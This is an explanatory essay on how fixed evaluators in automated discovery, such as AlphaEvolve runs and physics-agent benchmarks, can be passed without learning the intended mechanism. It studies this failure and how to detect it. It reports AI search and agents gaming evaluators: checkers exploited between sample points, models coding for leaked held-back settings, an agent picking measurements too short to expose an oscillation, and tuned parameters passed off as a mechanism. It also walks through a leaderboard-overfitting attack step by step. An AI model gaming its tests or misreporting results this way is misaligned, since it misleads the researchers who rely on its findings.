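# How frozen evaluators let strong search succeed without learning the intended mechanism

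## The claim and its terms

In automated scientific discovery, one computer program proposes answers to a research question and another tests them, often thousands of times and with no person checking each step. Li, Lin and colleagues argued in *Let the Abyss Stare Back* (March 2026) that if the test stays fixed, a strong enough search can pass it without finding the mechanism the task was meant to reveal. They call such a test a "frozen exam." They made this argument to motivate their own system, which builds new tests against each candidate while the search is running.

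The claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one, in the abstract, is that a search can succeed on a frozen evaluator without learning the intended mechanism. The stronger one, in the introduction, is a prediction that the search will eventually master the evaluator faster than it masters the science unless the evaluator adapts. The weaker version is hard to dispute, since a single example proves it. The evidence for the stronger version is more mixed. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models tune programs for graphics processors against a fixed set of settings, then ran each final program once on a setting that the search had not used. Of the 53 programs that beat their starting point by at least 5 per cent, 37 kept a gain on the unseen setting and 16 did not, though in two of those 16 the hardware left no room for a speedup. That is a serious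 failure rate, but it does not show that failure is inevitable.

The words "win" and "learn" do not imply intent here. Gallego did not instruct the models to cheat. A procedure that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a high-scoring result whether or not it has learned the intended mechanism.

### Propose, score, retain

A toy case shows the loop's three steps. Suppose someone wants a program that checks whether a whole number is divisible by 3. The exam is ten numbers with an answer key, and the score is how many the program gets right. The search has access to the numbers but not the key, and it starts from a program that always answers "no".

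1. Propose: the search makes one change to the current program. Say it adds a line: if the number is 51, answer "yes".
2. Score: the exam runs the changed program on all ten numbers and returns the count of right answers.
3. Retain: if the count went up, the changed program replaces the old one. If not, the search throws the change away. Either way it returns to the first step.

After ten rounds, one for each number on the list, the score is ten out of ten. The winning program is a list of the multiples of 3 that happened to be on the exam, so it answers "no" for 3,000. Although nobody disclosed the answer key, the scores revealed one answer per round, and every part of the loop worked as its builder intended.

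A *search process* is any procedure that proposes candidates, obtains scores for them and uses the scores to choose what to propose or keep. Examples include a program that edits programs and a team of researchers who adjust a model each time they see its place on a leaderboard. The *evaluator* is the procedure that gives each candidate a score or a verdict, including the data, the metric and any simulator, judge or checker it uses. In the toy case, the evaluator consists of the ten numbers, the key and the rule for counting.

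A search is *strong* when it has enough trials, and uses the feedback well enough, to reach high-scoring candidates by whatever route is easiest. The number of trials alone is a poor measure of strength. Random guessing takes 1,024 attempts on average to get ten yes-or-no questions all right, while the loop above takes ten. One of Gallego's language models also needed only ten rounds to find a program that ran twice as fast as the original on the measured settings but at about a third of the original's speed on the unseen one.

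### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, one of two Google DeepMind systems that come up constantly in this literature. In FunSearch, a language model writes short programs, and a fixed function named "evaluate" runs and scores them. The system discards programs that crash or give invalid output, stores the rest, and puts two of the better ones into the next prompt for the model to improve on. With around a million samples from the model, it produced, among other things, a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known in that dimension. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, on a grid with three values per coordinate.

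Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe FunSearch's successor in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the language models may change, and writes the function that returns the scores. The system works on whole files of code instead of one short function, and it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. The Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius has announced that AlphaEvolve is now generally available on Google's cloud service, so writing an evaluator for such a search is no longer limited to a few specialists.

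The frozen evaluator does no harm in the cap set problem, because anyone can check every triple in a set of 512 points and confirm that no three are in a line, however the set was found. Problems arise when the score stands in for something else. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a search optimises in place of the goal (Goodhart's law is a warning about putting pressure on proxies). The *intended mechanism* is the causal or structural rule that the test's designers wanted a successful candidate to capture. In the toy case, that rule is divisibility by 3. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, it is the shape of the object in an image rather than the background.

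The main earlier evidence that Li and colleagues cite is a search that AlphaEvolve ran against a proxy. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) looked for better activation functions, the simple formulas that the units of a neural network apply to their inputs. Testing each proposal on large networks would have taken too much compute, so their evaluator trained small networks on artificial curves and measured the error on inputs outside the training range. The search first rediscovered formulas from the literature, then found useful combinations of them. Later it produced elaborate functions that used statistics from the whole batch of examples passing through the network, instead of treating each number by itself. One of these, "turbulent", cut the average test error on the artificial curves to 0.030, against 0.093 for the standard formula,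 ReLU, but it did not do well on any new data set. Two plainer functions, with errors of 0.055 and 0.069 on the artificial curves, did better than ReLU overall on the new data sets.

This evaluator was more careful than most because its designers scored every proposal outside the training range, to catch formulas that fit only within it. But those scores also decided which proposals survived, so the search could exploit the batch statistics of the artificial data too.

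### What "frozen" means, and which data count as a test

An evaluator is *frozen* if it does not change during the search it scores. The term applies to a single run, because people do revise evaluators between runs. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) ran about eleven AlphaEvolve experiments on a problem in algebraic geometry. He kept the test cases and scoring fixed within each experiment, then looked at what had gone wrong and repaired them before the next. One run produced a candidate with no violations on any of the 71 test cases. After a counterexample to a conjecture about that candidate was found, Bérczi enlarged the list to 100 harder cases and searched again.

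The amount of this repair work a project needs seems to vary widely. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported that preparation usually took a few hours at most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the same system, describes subject experts spending many months on the constraints and rewards that would steer it to valid solutions. The two reports may well describe different users and problems. In both, though, a person adapts the evaluator between searches, and it stays frozen during each search.

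Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting data into training and test sets the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. *Training data* are the examples used to fit a candidate. *Validation data* are kept out of the fitting and used to compare candidates during the search. *Test data* are used to judge the final candidate. The examples come from a *distribution*, which is the range of possible examples and how often each one occurs. Researchers commonly divide one collection at random, so the training and test sets come from the same distribution, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

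Whether held-out data are validation or test data depends on how people use the scores. Once a team changes its model in response to a score on held-out data, the model depends on those data, and the classic guarantee no longer applies. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains this clearly. The ten numbers in the toy case are therefore validation data, even if everybody calls them the test. So are the settings on which Gallego's loop compared programs. His unseen setting was test data in the strict sense, because he used it once, at the end, and fed nothing back into the loop.

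### Three routes to an empty pass

A candidate can pass a frozen evaluator without the intended mechanism in three ways, each exposed by a different check. *Chance* means that the candidate fits accidents of the particular examples on the exam, as the list of multiples above does. Fresh data from the same source expose it because the accidents do not repeat. A *shared regularity* is a pattern that holds throughout the source, in both the training data and the exam, but is not part of the mechanism. Suppose the examiner drew the numbers from a pool in which every multiple of 3 was odd and every other number was even. The rule "odd means yes" would pass any number of exams from that pool, but would get only about half marks on data from a changed source, such as numbers picked at random below a thousand. A *scoring gap* is a difference between what the scoring rule checks and what the task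 states. If the scorer only looks for the right word somewhere in the output, a program that always prints "yes no" gets full marks on numbers from any source. More data will not expose this gap, so someone has to inspect the output or tighten the scoring rule.

Li and colleagues list shortcuts, regularities of the benchmark, artefacts of the laboratory and loopholes together, without distinguishing them. The distinction matters because a check aimed at one route to success can miss another. The order of the checks also matters. A candidate that fits chance patterns in the data will usually fail on data from a changed source too, so that failure alone does not show which route the candidate took. If the candidate has already passed on fresh data from the old source, chance is an unlikely explanation.

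All three routes occur outside toy cases. For chance, Sargsyan (2025) calculates in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* that a system testing two thousand false hypotheses overnight at the usual 5 per cent level will produce about a hundred "findings". His remedy includes keeping the validation data physically out of reach of the code that explores hypotheses.

Geirhos and colleagues give an example of a shared regularity. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when the layout changed, so it had used position rather than shape. Position here is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts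 the right answer on the available data but is not part of the intended mechanism. The distinction between chance and shared regularity is essentially theirs. They distinguish between features that fail even on new data from the same distribution and features that fail only when the distribution changes.

People who have run AlphaEvolve for long are familiar with scoring gaps. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" and trace part of it to checkers that test a condition at separate points instead of over the whole function. If a function has to be positive everywhere and the checker samples it at intervals, a candidate can be positive at every sample and negative in between. Bérczi met a similar problem in his first few runs. He was looking for a quantity that decreases as a geometric process advances, which can prove that the process ends. Some candidates used a count of certain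 objects that the process had created so far. That count acts as a clock, so a formula that uses it can decrease as the process advances without containing any geometry. He then restricted the formulas' inputs.

Two other failures can look similar. The first is memorising leaked answers, which needs no search against the evaluator because the answers reach the candidate from outside the loop. Three of Gallego's task descriptions, for example, disclosed the held-back setting by mistake, and some of the models wrote code specifically for it. The second is a search too weak to find anything, which ends with a poor score and so misleads nobody. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, could not get AlphaEvolve to match the best known result on several problems.

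## What counts as learning the mechanism

The toy search for a divisibility rule ended with a list of the multiples of 3 on its exam, and nobody would mistake that list for the rule. Scientific cases are harder to judge. A formula can predict every measurement so far and still be the wrong formula. Another can have exactly the right form and predict badly because one constant is slightly off. To say that a search passed a test without learning the mechanism, one needs a standard for what learning it would have involved. At least five are in use, here in rough order from weakest to strongest:

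1. Prediction in the tested range: the candidate is accurate on new examples of the kind that people used to fit it.
2. Prediction under new conditions: it stays accurate when the starting points, scales or durations change.
3. Correct response to interventions: it gives the right result when someone reaches into the system and changes a part of it.
4. Recovery of the generating rule: it matches the rule that produced the data.
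5. Support for further explanations: people can use it to explain or foresee things outside the original question.

A candidate gets a *predictive pass* if its predictions fall within the test's tolerance. *Mechanism recovery* means the candidate matches the rule that generated the data, and someone has to judge this separately from the predictions.

### What each standard misses

Accuracy in the tested range is weak evidence of accuracy outside it. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, where a language model runs experiments by placing particles and measuring where they go. In one world, the force between two particles rises, falls and reverses direction over time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 explored this world more than once under the same instructions. In one run, it guessed from short measurements that the force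 didn't change over time and fell off as one over the distance. It then chose even shorter measurements, too short to detect the oscillation, and submitted that law. In another run, it noticed the velocities swinging back and forth, measured for much longer, and found the oscillation within four rounds.

Varying the conditions does not always distinguish two rules, because they can agree under all those conditions and differ only when someone intervenes. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated room in which a red ball and a blue ball swap colours when they collide, and swap back when they collide again. The balls could be exchanging colours, or each could be flipping from red to blue or blue to red. Both rules correctly predict every collision between a red and a blue ball, whatever the speed or angle. OpenAI's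 GPT-6 Astra distinguished the rules by making two red balls collide. Both stayed red, as exchange predicts, whereas flipping would have turned both blue.

If the set of permitted interventions is small enough, a learner can respond correctly to all of them without having learned a rule. Suppose the toy examiner may ask about any number below a thousand. A learner with a list of the 333 multiples of 3 in that range can answer every question correctly, but will still be wrong about 3,000. Yang and colleagues accept this kind of limit in their grading, which counts two mechanisms as the same if they give the same observable predictions under every intervention that the room allows. That is sensible when the two differ only in wording. A program that adds up a number's digits and one that divides by 3 are both right about all whole numbers, so it would be odd to say that only one of them had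 the rule.

A learner can also recover the generating rule without learning why it holds. Wiemann and colleagues give the example of the Lorentz transformations, the equations that relate the measurements of observers in relative motion. Physicists derived them to fit electromagnetic phenomena before Einstein showed that they follow from the constancy of the speed of light. The equations were already correct, but Einstein's derivation gave a reason for them that physicists could apply elsewhere.

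A model can also guess the correct law. Yang and colleagues had another language model grade each report on whether the law was correct and whether the recorded experiments justified the claims. In the rooms with altered physics, Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support. GPT-6 Astra's experiments supported 97.6 per cent of its reports, but only 19.0 per cent gave the full law. For instance, it would report that two particular red balls attract each other, without establishing how the attraction depends on distance.

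### A network that predicts orbits without gravity

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which let him predict the planets' positions. Later that century, Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to other objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned that law.

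They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Within the tested range, its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of variation in the data that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

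They tested for the mechanism with *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished network a little further on a small set of new examples. They reasoned that a network which tracks the masses, distances and velocities that determine an orbit should need few examples to learn the force on a planet, since the force is a simple function of those quantities. They gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. The task was feasible, since a simple nearest-neighbour method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same share of examples.

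Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in a larger set of solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a model that had access to the true quantities.

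The paper's broader test is stronger evidence than its best-known result, the strange formulas. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so five odd formulas may only mean that the predictions were bad in five different ways. For the broader test, the researchers made a hundred small data sets, each of which labelled orbits with a different simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each one. If the network organised orbits by those physical quantities, the copies should have made similar predictions for physically similar orbits. Instead, they often made similar predictions for very different orbits and different predictions for very similar ones.

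A second experiment, on the board game Othello, shows more clearly what such a network learns in place of the mechanism. The researchers trained networks on lists of moves, and a network's top choice for the next move was legal about 90 per cent of the time. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the true one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, which is what its training had rewarded.

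Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own randomly initialised code, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read the coordinates back out of the codes, a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network without a good map of space cannot work out distances, and the force depends on distance.

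The researchers made three changes, each of which builds in an *inductive bias*, a preference for some kinds of solution over others. They fed in positions as continuous numbers, added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not accumulate when the network predicted many steps ahead, and shortened the network's memory. The first two changes were not enough to make the network learn a Newtonian model. With a memory of 100 past positions, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force only partly (about 0.9). With a memory of two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Predicting with Newton's law requires two positions because together they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

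The network with the longer memory also predicted better over long stretches, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. A search that varied memory length and used a frozen evaluator to keep whichever network predicted best would have kept the one that fits ellipses and discarded the one that computes forces.

The ellipses are correct for a single planet around a fixed sun. The difference would appear under an intervention, such as a collision that knocks the planet into a new orbit halfway through the record. The 100 past positions would then lie on two different ellipses, and a fit to all of them would be off. A network that works from the last two positions would be right again after two readings. Liu and colleagues speculate that there would be an advantage of this sort in unfamiliar situations.

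Their result also does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. They showed that a simple linear formula can recover the force from the network, but this does not prove that the network uses the force, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning test. They also knew what to look for, and they chose a memory of two because they knew the form of Newton's equation. A scientist studying an unknown law would not know either of these things.

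### Synthetic Universes

In the orbit experiments, researchers infer what a network has learned from indirect signs. When a language model writes its answer as an equation, they can check the equation directly. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) does this with Synthetic Universes, a benchmark that pairs familiar physical laws with altered "twins". The force of gravity falls with the square of distance in the ordinary world and with distance to the power 2.3 in the twin. Drag is proportional to speed in the ordinary world and to speed to the power 1.6 in the twin. The agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude Code with scientific software, received a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to return a law.

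Each law then went through two independent checks. For the predictive pass, a program ran the law forward on an unseen continuation of the observed path and on a new path with other starting conditions. The measure was the normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE), which is the typical distance between predicted and true positions divided by a fixed scale for the task. It had to stay within 0.10 on both paths. For mechanism recovery, a separate program compared the form of the law with the true one over a fixed range of inputs and treated algebraically equal equations as the same. The 20 answers that the software could read fell into all four cells:

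| | Mechanism recovered | Mechanism missed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive pass | 4 | 6 |
| Predictive fail | 3 | 7 |

Four of the six wrong laws that predicted well came from the drag twin, where all five runs passed on prediction but only one found the true exponent. In one of the other four runs, the agent's own analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true value, but the agent chose the familiar linear law because it was simpler. That law passed with an NRMSE of 0.0228 on the continuation and 0.0840 on the new path. Drag slows an object under either law, and the resulting paths can be much alike. A linear law for the altered pendulum had even lower errors, 0.0016 and 0.0068. It diverged from the true law only when the checker tested a wider range of angles.

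Both laws are wrong, so neither run recovered the mechanism. In the drag run, the agent had evidence for the better exponent and set it aside. In the pendulum run, the observations may not have contained enough information to tell the two kinds of law apart, in which case the fault lies with the experiment rather than the agent. Chauhan planned to settle this by fitting both kinds to the data and checking which fit better, but had not finished that analysis.

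On the gravity twin, by contrast, four of the five runs recovered an exponent near 2.3. In one of those four, the agent ruled out the familiar value of 2 because the orbit's long axis slowly turned. Yet only one of the five runs passed on prediction. Chauhan suggests, after the fact, that small errors in the constants built up over many orbits. This is plausible, because if a law of the right form makes each circular orbit take 1 per cent too long, then after ten orbits the predicted planet is a tenth of a turn out of place, which is about 60 per cent of the orbit's radius.

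A law with the right form but poor constants should count as recovery of the mechanism, though an incomplete one. It couldn't yet be used for navigation, but refitting a constant is usually much easier than finding the form of a law, and Chauhan plans a follow-up test that keeps the form and refits the scale. The case also shows that a candidate can meet a stronger one of the five standards while failing a weaker one. A search that judged candidates only by whether their predictions passed would have kept four wrong drag laws and discarded three right gravity laws.

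These numbers show that both mismatches occur, but not how often. Chauhan had graded 22 of 60 planned trials, and the software could not read two of those 22. All 22 used the same agent. Only two were in ordinary worlds, too few to compare with the twins, so it is still unclear whether familiarity with textbook physics caused the errors. One of the six wrong laws came from a family of tasks in which Chauhan later found a design fault. The agent never received its scores on the unseen paths, so the experiment shows that a wrong law can pass without any optimisation against the test, but not what search pressure adds.

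### Grading explanations

Chauhan's checker works because the answer is one equation and the experimenter knows the true one. For richer worlds and open research problems, people have tried to grade the explanation as well.

The DiscoverPhysics benchmark has 22 worlds, with features such as invisible matter, extra dimensions and forces that fade unusually fast. After up to 16 rounds of experiments, the agent submits a program that predicts how particles move and a short written explanation. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, marks the explanation against a rubric written by experts. To pass a world, the agent needs a normalised prediction error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

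Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models available in spring 2026, with five attempts per world. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest typical prediction error, 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Claude passed more often. It passed 26.4 per cent of worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts, compared with 21.7 and 36.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. Their average explanation scores, 0.61 and 0.59, are too close to rank. Prediction and explanation diverged more clearly when the researchers varied the number of rounds. Beyond four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. They interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then refine its constants.

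Explanation scores need checking too. In one world, the force comes from a "fractional" version of the Laplacian, the mathematical operator behind ordinary gravity. The open model Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law, which predicted the test paths almost perfectly. The judge gave its explanation 0.5, on the grounds that an inverse-square force belongs to the ordinary Laplacian in two dimensions. In fact, the ordinary Laplacian in two dimensions gives a force that falls as one over the distance, as in the benchmark's own gravity world, and one particular fractional version gives exactly an inverse square. Depending on the exponent in the fractional world, the model may have submitted a good approximation or the exact law without naming the fractional operator.

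*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu et al., 2026) moves from invented worlds to real research. Its 26 partly solved problems were assembled with ten scientists and span six fields, including neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics. Each agent gets a puzzling observation, a simulator to experiment with, and four hours on one advanced processor. It submits a mechanism to explain the observation, a program that makes predictions, and a log of its experiments. The program is scored on predictive accuracy. The mechanism is checked with yes-or-no questions, 306 across the benchmark, about whether particular scientific insights follow from it. For a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, one such insight is why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. A third check is whether the mechanism respects basic assumptions of the field.

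| | Predictive accuracy | Scientific insights | Problems with a violated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |

GPT-6 Astra comes within 1.4 points of the human reference on prediction but falls 40 points short on insights. The averages do not support the abstract's claim that agents surpass human scientists on prediction. Claude Fable 5.1 is a cleaner comparison for Astra, since both had the same time limit and the same judges. Fable matches Astra's predictive accuracy but scores 13 points higher on insights, so agents that predict equally well can evidently differ a good deal in their insights.

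The measured gap between the agents and the humans may be inaccurate. The reference is the best mechanism scientists have found so far, and they had no four-hour limit. The insight questions also draw partly on those scientists' findings. Geng and colleagues let the agents search the web but blocked the source papers, though a model may have been trained on some of them. An agent would get no credit for a true and interesting finding that the questions didn't cover.

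The judging is biased in the opposite direction, towards higher scores. The two language models that graded the insights, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could run further experiments to explore the consequences of an agent's mechanism, so part of the agent's score reflects the judge's work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.4 per cent when the judges had access to the simulator and 22.7 per cent when they did not. Human experts who reviewed some of the submissions thought the automated marks were too generous in places. In a neuroscience task, one agent had adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the simulated response matched the target, then presented the adjusted values as the mechanism.

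Part of the gap also seems to reflect what the agents were aiming at. When Geng and colleagues put the insight questions into the instructions for two of the problems, the insight portion of Claude Fable 5.1's overall score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. They point out that this is unnatural, since scientists do not know in advance what insights a mechanism will yield. It also lets an agent work towards the questions, which makes good answers weaker evidence that its mechanism would support an explanation nobody had thought to ask for.

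### Ptolemy and Copernicus

The definition is harder to apply to the history of astronomy than to any of these benchmarks. In the second century Ptolemy described a stationary Earth, with each planet moving on a small circle whose centre travelled around a larger one. In 1543 Copernicus published a system with the Sun near the centre and the Earth in motion, but he kept the circles and also needed small extra ones. The two systems predicted the positions of the planets about equally well. An evaluator that scored those predictions to the accuracy of the time would have given no good reason to prefer Copernicus's system.

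New conditions only partly separated Ptolemy's model from Copernicus's and its other rivals. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement, in which Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun. But the phases fit both Copernicus's system and Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Astronomers could not use interventions to separate the models because they could not move a planet.

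Matching the generating rule exactly is too strict a test of learning the mechanism. Copernicus would fail it too, because the planets' orbits are not circles, yet he had clearly learned something that Ptolemy had not. In Ptolemy's system, every outer planet's motion on its small circle is synchronized with the Sun, but the system doesn't explain why. In the Copernican system, the planets share this timing because we observe them from an Earth that circles the Sun once a year. The Copernican system also fixes the planets' relative distances from the Sun, which Ptolemy's geometry does not. Kepler and Newton could build on both the explanation and the distances.

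A candidate can learn part of a mechanism, so asking only whether it learned the mechanism, yes or no, is too coarse. Copernicus was right that the planets orbit the Sun, but he was wrong about the shape of the orbits and had no law of force. Similarly, Chauhan's gravity runs got the exponent right and the constants probably wrong. Anyone who judges that a candidate has recovered the mechanism should state which part of the rule it has recovered, and a test's designers should decide beforehand which part they want.

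### Is prediction enough?

The theologian Andreas Osiander wrote in an unsigned preface to Copernicus's book that astronomical hypotheses need not be true or even probable, as long as the calculations agree with the observations. In this view, called *instrumentalism*, a theory is a tool for making predictions, and asking whether it also captures the real mechanism adds nothing useful.

An instrumentalist can find support in the experiments above. The network that fits ellipses predicted orbits better than the one that computes forces, so anyone who wants to know where the planet will be should use it. The linear drag law was within tolerance on every path that Chauhan tested. Mechanism recovery is also easy to grade only in a simulated world, where someone wrote the rule. In nature no one has the true rule to compare a theory against, so every check on a theory is ultimately a check on some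 prediction. Yang and colleagues come close to accepting this view when they grade mechanisms by their predictions under allowed interventions.

Much of this is right, but it does not make the original test sufficient. If the stronger standards amount to predictions across a wider range of circumstances, the circumstances that matter depend on where people will use the result. Suppose the linear drag law from earlier gives the correct force at some speed. At ten times that speed, the true force is about 40 times as large, but the law predicts only a tenfold increase, so its prediction is too low by a factor of about four. This error doesn't affect someone who works only at the tested speeds, but someone who uses the law to design a faster vehicle will badly underestimate the drag.

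Whether a result counts as learning the mechanism also depends on what people claim for it. It is true that the linear law predicts these paths to within the stated tolerance, but false that drag in this world is proportional to speed, even at the speeds where the law works. For FunSearch's cap set, the claim is only that such a set exists, so there is no further mechanism to ask about.

Widening the test to cover the intended use, as an instrumentalist might suggest, is good advice when that use is known in advance. But people apply scientific results in situations nobody listed when the test was written, and a frozen evaluator covers only the range its designers chose before the search began. Knowing the generating rule is valuable mainly because the rule extends to those unlisted cases. A preference for simple rules is no substitute for that knowledge, since the agent chose the wrong drag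 law because it was simple. Chauhan makes the more modest recommendation that a verifier should state whether it certifies prediction under specified conditions, recovery of the mechanism, or both. For the linear drag law, the certificate would cover the tested paths but not the exponent.

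## Passing by chance when one data set is used many times

In Sargsyan's example, 2,000 overnight tests of false hypotheses at the 5 per cent level gave about a hundred false positives, but far fewer tests are enough to make at least one likely. Twenty independent tests at the same level give a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive, and a hundred give more than 99 per cent. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem.

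Good remedies exist for passing by chance when each hypothesis is tested on fresh data. Chance passes are harder to correct for in a search process, because it tests on the same data repeatedly and uses each score to decide what to try next.

### Counting the tests

The usual aim is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Sargsyan's system does this with LORD ("levels based on recent discovery"). Each test uses up some of the permitted error and each discovery restores some, so the threshold for the next test rises after a discovery and falls during a run of tests without one.

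In Sargsyan's illustration, a system tries five ideas for improving a classifier. Each idea gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the idea makes no difference. The first idea passes because its p-value is no higher than the threshold of 0.00027, and this raises the threshold for the second to 0.00247. The second idea has a p-value of 0.048, so it fails, though it would have passed at the ordinary 5 per cent level. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, some of them true, testing everything at 5 per cent produced a false discovery rate of 41 per cent, while Sargsyan's system kept it near 1 per cent.

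The drawback is missed discoveries. Under the settings in the illustration, a system that had found nothing in its first 1,999 tests would need a p-value of about one in ten million to pass the 2,000th.

LORD's guarantee also requires that earlier test results not raise a false hypothesis's chance of getting a low p-value. Sargsyan therefore gives each hypothesis its own slice of the validation data. This is sound, but splitting 10,000 examples among 2,000 hypotheses leaves only five for each. Systems such as AlphaEvolve instead score thousands of candidates on the same examples, so accounting for the number of tests is not enough to preserve the guarantee.

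### Four hundred random submissions

Reusing a data set does little harm if people choose all their candidates before they see any score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from a standard bound for this case: with *k* candidates and *n* held-out examples, the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*). With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, all the scores are within 2.2 percentage points of the truth for 400 candidates, and within only 3.0 points for a million.

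The bound no longer applies once a candidate depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt's attack shows how much this matters. Suppose the organisers of a competition set each of its 10,000 yes-or-no labels by tossing a coin, so every method has a true accuracy of 50 per cent. An attacker submits 400 random lists of answers and sees the score of each.

The number of right answers on a random list has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50, which is half a percentage point. The largest of 400 draws from a normal distribution is on average just under three standard deviations above the mean, so the best list scores about 51.5 per cent.

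The attacker can do much better by combining the lists:

1. Flip every list that scored below 50 per cent, turning each "yes" into "no" and the reverse. A list that scored 49.6 now scores 50.4.
2. Work out the average score after flipping. A normal draw is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations away from its mean, so the lists now score about 50.4 per cent.
3. Let all 400 lists vote on each label. Each list is right with probability 0.504, so the expected number of right votes is 201.6, with a standard deviation of 10.
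4. Find how often the majority is right. It needs more than 200 right votes, and the expected number is 0.16 standard deviations above that. A normal distribution puts the chance at about 56 per cent.

The vote scores roughly √(*k*/*n*)/π above 50 per cent, as long as *k* is much smaller than *n*. Blum and Hardt proved that this gain grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). They discard the lists that score below 50 per cent instead of flipping them, so about half the votes remain and the score is about 54.5 per cent.

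The true accuracy is still 50 per cent, because new labels would be new coin tosses. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. With more submissions, the vote's score on those 4,000 rose further above its score on the other 8,000, which stayed near 50 per cent.

The bound holds for the first 400 lists because the attacker wrote them before seeing any scores. Only the vote depends on the scores, and its measured accuracy is off by 6 points, where the bound for fixed candidates allowed 2.2. One round of feedback was enough to cause this error, because each score gives a little information about whether a list does slightly better or worse than chance on this data set, and the vote combines that information from all 400 lists. A single random list would almost never score 56 per cent by luck, since that is twelve standard deviations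 above the mean.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

Competition organisers knew about this risk before they had much theory for it. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, limited how often people could submit and rounded the scores it published. It also kept part of the test set for a private leaderboard, which decided the final ranking. Blum and Hardt point out that the rounding was far too fine to help. Rounding begins to obstruct the attack only when it is coarser than about 1/√*n*, which is one percentage point for 10,000 labels, but Kaggle rounded to the fifth decimal place.

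Adding random noise to the scores is another option, but on its own it only slows the attack. If the organisers of the coin-toss competition added noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point to every score, the attacker would flip some lists it shouldn't, and the vote would score about 53 per cent instead of 56. The attacker could get back to 56 by submitting five times as many lists.

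Cynthia Dwork and colleagues combined noise with a rule for when to answer from the held-out data. Their method is the reusable holdout, and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm for it called *Thresholdout*. An analyst asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout. If the two figures agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst gets the training figure. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout figure with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

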